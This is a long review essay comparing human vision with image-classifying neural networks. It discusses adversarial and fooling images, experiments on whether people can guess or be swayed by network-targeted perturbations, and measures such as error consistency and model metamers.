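Even if non-robust features predict labels, they may not correspond to anything about cats or dogs themselves. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, an artefact, such as a lens flare in a photograph. The flare helps predict where the light source is, but it comes from the camera as much as from the scene, and someone standing there would not see it. Similarly, a non-robust feature might be a by-product of how networks process pictures.

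A feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look plain to people. A biologist who ignored these contrasts might not understand why a mating display works. Buckner suggests that some non-robust features could be like these contrasts, and that networks might make scientific discoveries by using patterns that people can't grasp.

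The "riddle" in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the riddle is why people expect future emeralds to be green rather than grue. One answer, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Networks do not share this history, so they may generalise from features that predict well but seem as unnatural to people as "grue".

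One of Buckner's two proposed ways to look for artefacts is to apply very different methods to the same data, because a feature that appears with all of them is less likely to come from any one method. The evidence so far is mixed. Non-robust features help networks of several designs, which suggests that they are not quirks of a single network, but Li and colleagues found them much less useful under a different kind of training.

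The other way is to intervene. Buckner describes a forest where flickering sunlight regularly caused him to see an aura, a jagged pattern some people see during a migraine. The aura reliably predicted that he was in that forest, but taking medicine to stop it would have changed nothing about the trees. Researchers could test a non-robust "cat" feature similarly by changing something about a real cat and checking whether the feature changes in new photographs. They would have to guess which property of the cat produces the feature, because the experiment with mislabelled images doesn't show which one it is.

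## Can people guess which label the network chose?

If a network labels a pattern "baseball" because of its red stitching, a person who looks for the reason might be able to guess the label. Zhou and Firestone tested this by asking volunteers to "think like a machine". Their images came from attacks designed only to fool a network, without considering human vision.

The volunteers took part online, usually 200 in each experiment. They read that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and in all but one experiment they had to guess those labels.

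### Eight experiments

Four of the experiments used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. In the simplest, participants saw each image with two labels, the one the network chose and one picked at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of them scored above chance.

A random alternative can make the task too easy. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran another experiment that used the network's second choice as the alternative ("pretzel" for the blob). This time 91% of participants agreed with the network more often than not, but people preferred its first choice for only 71% of the images.

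In the other two experiments, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer and another said what the image was. In both groups, about nine in ten participants scored above chance. Average agreement with the machine was nearly identical, at about 10%, so people in both groups probably chose the label that the picture most resembled.

The remaining experiments used other kinds of adversarial image:

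- **Coloured static.** People saw eight images of static together with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static that matched best. Zhou and Firestone point out that a close look reveals a small "object" in each image, often near the centre.
- **Handwritten digits.** Changes to as many as 14% of the pixels had made a network misread each digit. People had to choose which wrong digit it had seen.
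- **Photographs with a corner patch.** These came from Karmon and colleagues, whose patches often look like small pictures of the chosen object. People agreed with the network above chance on all 22 images.
- **Computer models of solid objects.** A surface pattern made a network misclassify each object from several angles. It labelled an orange "power drill", for instance.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) offers simpler explanations for two of these results than insight into the network. People's accuracy on the static improved during the experiment, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign that practice helps. But all eight images stayed on the screen and each was the right answer once, so people could improve by ruling out the ones they had already used. With the digits, people tended to answer "8" whatever the network had chosen.

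### Two matches out of 48

A participant can score above chance while rarely agreeing with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to measure how strong the agreement was. Someone who picks at random from 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the network once on average, so two matches counted as above chance, even though the person disagreed with the network on the other 46 images. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance.

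Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would do under this rule. About 26% would get two or more matches by chance, and 37% would get exactly one. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% means that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network.

Average agreement is the share of images on which a participant chose the network's label, averaged over all participants. The table compares the two measures.

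| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, name the image | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
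| Digits | nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Corner patches | network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Solid objects | network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Average agreement is above chance in every row, but often only slightly. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on at least half of the images.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* used a stricter count, which included only people whose scores were unlikely to be due to luck. In the simplest experiment, people needed 32 matches out of 48 to qualify instead of 25, and the share who did fell from 98% to 81.2%. For the static, the share fell from 81% to 8.4%. But people made only eight choices about the static and needed five matches to qualify, so this count would miss most people with a modest ability.

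Firestone reviewed the 2020 paper, and the journal published the reviews and the replies. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, defended the original count by comparing it to a diet trial. If 95% of dieters in a trial lose some weight, the claim that the diet is totally ineffective is false, even if nobody loses much. Zhou and Firestone had likewise wanted to refute the claim that fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and for that it was enough that nearly everyone did slightly better than chance.

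Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that such images can exist, and had noticed that some were recognisable once the label was known. They also pointed to Zhou and Firestone's phrase "surprisingly universal agreement", which sounds like a claim about how much people agree with the network. The original count answers the question in the diet analogy, but average agreement is a better guide to how closely people's choices resemble a network's, and it shows only a weak resemblance.

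### Labels that fit equally well

The network had chosen among 1,000 labels, while most participants had chosen among far fewer. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that random alternatives made the network's label too easy to pick out. They took ten of the patterned images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw it with three labels for objects that shared visible features with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", this second group's alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

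People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternative labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence, even though the similar labels were also among those it could choose.

A simple correction for guessing helps to compare experiments with different numbers of labels. If people knew the network's answer for some images and guessed the rest, the share they knew would be

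share known = (agreement − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

This gives 48% with one random alternative, 33% with three and 8% with all 48 labels. The decline suggests that people were ruling out labels that looked wrong, which works less well when more of the remaining labels look plausible. If they had recognised certain images, the share should have stayed about the same. Haste may explain some of the decline, since the reviewer noted that people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read 48 labels. It is a much less likely explanation for the drop to 5% with three similar alternatives, because those participants had only four labels to read.

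The experiments with 48 labels show the same pattern. When people guessed the network's label, it was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance, but it was the most popular answer for only a quarter of the images. When people named the images themselves, a majority agreed with the network on only one, which the network labeled "chainlink fence" and which does look like a chainlink fence.

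The reviewer objected that the test with similar labels was close to circular, because the researchers had chosen labels that they thought fitted the images and then found that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues accepted this risk and did not claim that agreement would be equally low with all 1,000 labels. Their main conclusion requires only that some labels the network rejected seem about as good to people as the one it chose, so it doesn't depend on the exact figure.

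Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people find an image easier to decipher when many networks agree about it. They selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten CNNs gave the same label. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, and slightly less often than chance when they were similar.

The result with similar labels is less impressive than it looks, because two choices made people less likely to agree with the network. The alternatives were based on what 20 other people had said they saw in the images, and one of the researchers had removed any image that looked like a real example of its label. But the results were close to those for the ten earlier images, on which the networks agreed less with one another, so agreement between networks did not seem to make the labels easier for people to guess.

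Zhou and Firestone had proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture, that people will tend to think an attack's images resemble the chosen object if the attack works on an accurate network, uses visible noise, keeps working under different conditions and transfers to other networks. The result with random labels fits this conjecture. The result with similar labels shows how limited the conjecture is, because an image can resemble a volcano and still look at least as much like a lamp.

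### Images that people could not decipher

People's agreement with a network also depends on which image stands for a label. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five images evolved by Nguyen and colleagues looked most and least like the object. They then tested new participants on the chosen images, using random alternative labels. Agreement was well above chance for the images that looked most like their objects and below chance for those that looked least like them, although the network was equally confident about both groups. For "tile roof", agreement fell from 75% for one image to about 17% for another. So guessing the label of one "tile roof" image doesn't mean people know what the network treats as a tile roof.

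The reviewer replied that anyone who deliberately picks the hardest images will find low agreement. Zhou and Firestone had predicted that attacks would produce some images that people could decipher and some that they could not, and had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper. That was fairer than picking images to suit a hypothesis, although the images displayed in a paper may not be typical of those the method produces. The result can depend heavily on which images are chosen. In an earlier study, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), people chose among ten labels, and their agreement with the network ranged from about 5% for one pattern to 59% for another.

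People found it even harder to guess the network's label for fooling images made for networks that read digits. With ten possible answers, they agreed with the network on 13.5% of the patterned images and 10.4% of the static ones, compared with 26% for images made for ImageNet networks. The 13.5% is statistically above chance, but people generally preferred to answer "0" or "1", which could account for much of the difference.

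In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make their own images of static. One of two ImageNet networks gave each image the chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw photographs of the object and picked which of three static images matched it. Their agreement with the network was at chance for both networks and was not significantly above chance for any image.

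The reviewer accepted this result but suggested that it might be due to the human eye rather than to how people recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone had made a similar argument about the panda. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from, but noted that the change in such images is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

The limits of human eyesight cannot explain all the disagreement. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same evolutionary method made some patterns people could decipher and others they could not, and the network is unlikely to have used invisible details only in the second group. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. This argument is convincing for the patterned images, but it leaves open whether people failed on the new static because they could not see the relevant details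 or because those details meant nothing to them.

### What a task allows an observer to show

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that different answers don't always reveal different abilities. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what that person does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they lack the motor control to hold on to them.

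Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as the eye's blurred view of a scene. They can give people a machine's limitation, such as a fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task to each group. For example, people can recognise an airplane from a small tile of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly when the tile gets slightly smaller. CNNs' accuracy seemed to fall gradually, until researchers used tiles that suited the CNNs and found the same sudden drop.

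In the experiments with fooling images, people had to choose from given labels, as the network does. A person free to answer might describe one image as black and white bars, but the network can only output a label from its list, and it outputs "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. An ordinary classifier has no way to express this difference. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that critics often compare machines with an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

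Firestone expects some differences to remain even in fairer tests. Researchers trained nine CNNs to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best CNN learned almost nothing from a million. People and CNNs chose between the same two answers, and the shapes were easy to see, so Firestone concludes that these CNNs lacked the ability to judge sameness.

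By the same standard, it is not fair to compare people choosing between two labels with a network choosing among 1,000. Giving people all 1,000 would be impractical, but the test with similar labels is closer to the network's task than the test with random ones, because it includes some of the strongest competitors to the label the network chose.

The fixed list of 1,000 labels explains why a network names an object at all, but not why its confidence is above 99%. Participants in the 2019 study by Dujmović and colleagues rated their own confidence far below the network's average of 99.6%. For the fluorescent orange curve, people can see why "volcano" is a better answer than most of the other labels, but they have little reason to prefer it to "table lamp". The network either used a cue they missed or gave much more weight to one they saw.

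## Can adversarial changes mislead people?

In the experiments on guessing labels, people tried to work out a machine's answer, but Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks designed for networks can change people's own answers. An image that fools many networks at once is more likely to fool another one, and they relied on this effect, called transfer, to try to fool people.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

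Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten CNNs together. They put an extra layer in front of the networks to imitate the eye's blurred view away from the centre, so that the attack could not depend on details people would miss. The pictures came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a cat so that the networks classified it as a dog. The perturbation was limited to 32 steps out of 255, which was enough for people to notice on the screen, but someone with time to look would generally still see a cat. The attacks also worked 57% to 89% of the time on two networks outside the group.

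The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten bursts of high-contrast noise followed, and participants pressed one of two buttons. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up as extra errors. The short exposure also limits feedback in the visual system. The researchers left out photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs and people could have answered from the grass alone.

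Any noise can lower people's accuracy by hiding an ear or breaking up an outline. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped version is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the two outside networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. This pattern held for 22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for the vegetables and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. The average difference for spiders and snakes was only borderline significant. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, apparently from the same data, that the upright perturbation raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points.

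Flipping does not rule out the possibility that an upright perturbation, which follows the contours of the animal, might simply be hiding the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Another condition addresses this by leaving out the correct label. Participants might see an airplane altered towards "dog", with the perturbation limit raised slightly to 40, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of the airplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, yet people chose the label targeted by the attack more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was clear in their quicker answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

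Elsayed and colleagues claim an effect only on people with limited time. They suggest that people with more time might resist either because feedback in the visual cortex makes human vision more robust or because ordinary one-directional networks do not help to find the perturbations that could fool them. But when Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was still higher with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). They accept that hidden details may explain some of this difference, and so some of the original effect.

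### Two altered pictures and no time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

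| Photograph | The two versions | Chose the version the networks favoured | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | more "cat" and less "cat" | 53% to 55% | one version may just be sharper |
| Another object | towards "cat", and the same change mirrored | 55% to 57% | one version may look more distorted |
| Another object | towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 55% to 57% | the question makes little sense |

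The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four perturbation sizes. Guessing would give 50%. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was reliably above chance even at 2 steps.

The last experiment best controls for people simply picking the more distorted picture. Participants saw the same kind of pair, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". They picked the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted omelette would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50%. In the mirrored experiment, people found the unmirrored version more distorted, but a separate test showed that they did not choose on that basis.

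### Why a small bias differs from seeing another object

At 2 steps, people in the last experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. After the previous section's correction for guessing, these rates are equivalent to choosing the predicted picture without guessing on 4% of trials for people and 71% for the network.

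These participants could make their choices without mistaking an omelette for a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When asked to name single pictures, people made few errors even at 16 steps.

The side-by-side comparison can detect an influence that is far too weak to change what someone sees. Suppose a photograph of a vase provides 10 units of evidence for "vase", and its two versions provide 1.0 and 1.1 units for "cat". A person naming either picture will say "vase", because the evidence for it is stronger by about 9 units. But when someone is asked which picture is more cat-like, the evidence for "vase" doesn't affect the choice because it is the same in both. Only the difference of 0.1 matters. Random variation in perception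 will often reverse that difference, but people will still choose the version with 1.1 units slightly more than half the time. In an attacked network, by contrast, the evidence for "cat" rises above the evidence for "vase".

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This fits the idea of non-robust features, if people give very little weight to patterns that networks rely on heavily. Some of the perturbations' influence on people may instead come from faint shapes. When participants compared perturbations made with a CNN and with a vision transformer, they preferred the transformer's, which contained stronger edges, but the difference in edge strength predicted their choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

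### Robust networks find changes that do alter reports

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found perturbations that change what most people report seeing. They used PGD to make perturbations with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and compared them with perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

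The limit applied to the length of the whole perturbation. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two pictures of this size can be at most about 388 apart, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognise objects under random noise of length 30. At that length, perturbations from the robust network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Perturbations from the ordinary network had hardly any effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same length, had hardly any effect either.

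If a change of length 30 were spread evenly over the picture, it would shift each pixel value by about 20 steps, which allows a rough comparison with the other experiments.

| Perturbation | Steps out of 255 | Observer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | about 1 | GoogLeNet | "panda" became "gibbon" |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | up to 2 | people, no time limit | 52% chose the predicted picture |
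| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | up to 16 | people, no time limit | few errors in naming the object |
| Gaziv and colleagues | about 20 on average | people, 200 milliseconds | about 90% of answers changed |
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32 | people, 63 or 71 milliseconds | about 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped version |

People therefore needed a change about 20 times as large as the one that fooled GoogLeNet. The gap is much smaller for robust networks. People needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained robust ResNet-50 did to switch answers at the same rate.

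The table shows that size alone does not determine a perturbation's effect on people. The perturbations from the robust network were smaller than those in the brief-glimpse experiment but changed far more answers, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. The comparison with an ordinary ResNet-50 is cleaner because it comes from the same study and used perturbations of the same size. It supports the idea that people have weaknesses that ordinary networks do not help to find. The robust network was a one-directional CNN, so finding these weaknesses does not require a model with feedback.

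Whether such a perturbation fools people or changes what the picture shows is partly a matter of definition. Elsayed and colleagues could keep the original label because people with time to look would usually still give it. That assumption is doubtful when 90% of answers change. If a perturbation gives a dog the visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. It is still surprising that a change less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs is enough to change people's answers.

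### Effects in the brain

A perturbation might affect the visual system without changing what a person reports. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned the brains of 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. Participants saw the pictures unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from two attacks that made a CNN answer "gibbon". They pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate.

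Accuracy was 97.5% on the unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% on the attacked ones and 99.2% on those with random noise. These differences were not significant. The patterns of brain activity did differ slightly. Those for the attacked pictures weakly but significantly resembled the CNN's responses to the unaltered pictures, while those for the other two sets did not. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual cortex registers adversarial noise and that later processing corrects for it.

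The scans are too noisy to establish such a correction, and the task could easily have missed an effect on perception. Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and a person who mistook all of these for gibbons would still have answered correctly, because a gibbon is also animate. Near-perfect accuracy also makes it hard to detect a small influence like the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

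Recordings from monkeys show much larger effects on individual parts of the brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Over six days, they repeatedly fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations and showed these to the monkey. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

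Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) controlled the response more precisely in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They tried to raise the activity of chosen neural sites in three monkeys while leaving neighbouring sites unchanged. One site produced 54 to 294 spikes per second for a set of ordinary photographs. Perturbations that the researchers found nearly invisible raised its average to 514, while activity at the other recorded sites typically changed little.

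The researchers did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this region may correspond to the same perception, which would explain how a site can respond strongly to a change that people barely notice. A few sensitive sites are therefore weak evidence that the animal would misidentify the object.

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) connects neurons with behaviour more directly. The researchers made targeted changes to pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise, which changed people's answers more than half the time in each of three directions. Making noise look like a human face was easiest, perhaps because people readily see faces in random patterns and had been told to look for faces. Only four or five people judged each picture, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the changes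 were not subtle.

### Illusions, glimpses and adversarial errors

The main difference between human mistakes and the panda error is the size of the change needed to cause them. In experiments by Skog and colleagues, unaltered scenes could mislead people when shown for 100 milliseconds. The Ponzo illusion depends on converging lines, which are a large and visible part of the drawing. Elsayed and colleagues note that illusions generally do not look like small perturbations of photographs. The causes may sometimes be similar, though. Researchers optimised the surface texture of an approaching object so that a network based on the wiring of the fly's visual system would fail to predict a collision. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that this texture disrupted the same motion signals as reverse-phi, an illusion in which flipping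 light and dark between frames makes motion seem to reverse.

People's confidence differed between these cases. GoogLeNet chose "gibbon" with near-total confidence, while people choosing the more cat-like omelette felt that they were guessing. In the brief-glimpse experiment, people tended to answer more slowly when the perturbation competed with a correct label, which suggests hesitation, but response time is only an indirect measure of confidence. A classic illusion is more like the network's error, because people have no doubt that the upper line in the Ponzo drawing looks longer, even if they know that the lines are equal.

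Looking longer helps people correct many mistakes about briefly shown scenes and find a camouflaged snake, but it does not remove the Ponzo illusion. The perturbations that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found had much the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, though no participant had unlimited time to study the picture. An ordinary classifier cannot benefit from a second look, because running it again on the same pixels gives the same answer.

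People usually share illusions, and they often agree about strange pictures too. Reznik and colleagues predicted a person's choice from the majority choice of other people with 85% to 87% accuracy, using images on which robust networks disagree. Networks also share many errors with one another, as images made to fool one network often fool others. People and networks agree much less with each other. In the three experiments with pairs of pictures, the correlation between people's bias on each picture and that of a network not used to make it was only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18.

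## Networks trained to resist attack still disagree with people

If a person and a network each misclassify a fifth of a set of images, they may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Their accuracy is the same either way, so researchers measure agreement by comparing their answers image by image. Networks still disagree with people after adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the correct label on attacked photographs.

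### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree in this sense by luck, so the measure allows for the agreement that unrelated errors would produce. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

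expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each classify 80 out of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 80%. Their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

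A value of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that the observers always fail on the same images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret the values in between in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. For two equally accurate observers, a value of 0.375 would result if one copied the other's successes and failures on 37.5% of the images and was independent on the rest.

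Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, counting the shape as the correct label. It averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system, had a consistency of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

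The gap is less striking given the difference in accuracy. People chose the shape for 77.5% of these images on average, and ResNet-50 for 18%. Even if people got right every image that ResNet-50 did, its error consistency with them could not exceed about 0.12. The low score therefore mostly reflects the earlier finding that ResNet-50 seldom follows shape in these images. CORnet-S also chose the shape for 18%, so the two networks' consistency with each other had no such limit.

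Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found another problem, this time with line drawings. The original study had converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of related labels. This made the networks favour certain categories, and the shared bias raised their agreement with one another. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to choose among the 16 categories, the networks no longer agreed unusually well.

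Larger comparisons have nevertheless found the same difference between people and networks. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 52 networks to distorted photographs and calculated the uncertainty in each score. People were still more consistent with one another than with the networks, but networks ranked next to each other had scores too close to separate. With 400 images, the uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that more recent networks have an error consistency with people of 0.15 to 0.45.

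### Comparing errors at the same difficulty

Mistakes are also hard to compare when the images differ in difficulty, and a level of blur has no obvious equivalent in noise or low contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 14 kinds of distortion on a common scale by measuring how much each level of distortion lowered people's accuracy. They first converted each accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), and then calculated

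difficulty score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average on undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted images

On undistorted images, people's log-odds averaged 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 50%, where the log-odds are zero, scores −2.14 ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6. Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions into four levels of difficulty. They left out the hardest level, at which people were only guessing, and compared 31 networks with people under mild and strong distortion.

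Besides error consistency, they measured whether two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label more often than they would by chance. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the value for pairs of people, so a network that agrees with people as much as people agree with one another would score 1.

Under mild distortion, vision-language models and CNNs matched people better than vision transformers did, although the vision transformers were typically more accurate than the CNNs on undistorted images. Under strong distortion, vision-language models and vision transformers matched people about equally well, and better than CNNs did. Vision-language models were thus the most consistently human-like, but no network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

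Xu and colleagues matched the images by how difficult they were for people, but this does not make the networks' accuracies equal. Under strong blur, people were often more accurate than the networks, and the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Part of that fall may be due to the difference in accuracy, which limits how high error consistency can be. The comparison also cannot show that learning from text made the vision-language models more human-like, because CLIP had learned from far more images than the CNNs and most of the vision transformers, which had learned from the standard ImageNet photographs.

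### Images that a network cannot tell apart

The networks in that comparison had ordinary training. Feather and colleagues studied the effect of adversarial training using the altered noise images described earlier, which produce activity matching that produced by a photograph in one layer of a network, and so in every later layer. They call these images model metamers. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour.

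Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people, though still only partly, and other kinds of training helped less. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations did not help as much, so the direction of the perturbations matters. Training on restyled photographs, which makes networks follow shape more often, did not help. Metamers from the last layers of networks trained without labels were mostly unrecognisable.

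Adversarial training may help only partly because it directly penalises only the fault that adversarial images reveal, a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore. Metamers reveal the opposite fault, insensitivity to changes that people notice. Adversarial training has no term that penalises this insensitivity, so any improvement there is a side effect.

Two modified versions of the 2012 CNN resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often, mainly those from its middle layers. That version removes fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, so that the detail cannot turn into false patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and receives noise during training.

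Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Like people, the other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from quirks of the individual network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. This also means a test that is not designed to detect a particular network's quirks can easily miss them.

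### Making two networks disagree

One way to find such quirks is to search for images on which two networks give different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that at least one of the networks must then be wrong. Researchers can find these images first and ask people about them afterwards, without having to assume, as they do with adversarial images, that a small change leaves the correct label intact.

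For a cat and a horse, the search adjusts an image to maximise the smallest of four numbers: network A's probability for "cat", one minus its probability for "horse", network B's probability for "horse", and one minus its probability for "cat". If A gives 90% to "cat" and 5% to "horse", while B gives 80% to "horse" and 10% to "cat", the numbers are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues counted a search as successful if its score reached 0.75. A network's probabilities need not add up to 100%, because the researchers had changed the final step so that a network could assign high probabilities to several objects or to none.

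In one experiment, 60 people viewed images made this way and ordinary photographs, and rated how likely each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories was to be present. Adversarially trained networks predicted the ratings better than ordinary networks did. The best predictor was a network trained both to label images and to estimate how probable the images themselves are. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. On the ordinary photographs alone, a VGG16 without adversarial training was the best predictor, so the robust networks' advantage came from the constructed images.

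These results gave adversarial training some support, but the images were tiny, and many showed nothing that people could recognise, especially those made so that two ordinary networks would disagree. A network that labels static as an object clearly differs from human vision, but such an image cannot show where the network and a person would place the boundary between two real categories.

### Images that divide robust networks

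Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator, BigGAN, to produce object-like pictures. They compared the four robust ImageNet networks listed earlier: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The method was as follows:

1. Choose two of the four networks and give each a different target from eight labels, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Give the generator 130 numbers, of which 128 vary the picture and two set the mixture of the two categories.
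3. Run both networks on the picture and add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities they give to their own targets. A low total means that both networks are confident in different labels.
4. Use an evolutionary search to vary the 130 numbers and lower the total, for up to 500 rounds.
5. Keep the three most divisive pictures for each combination of networks and labels.

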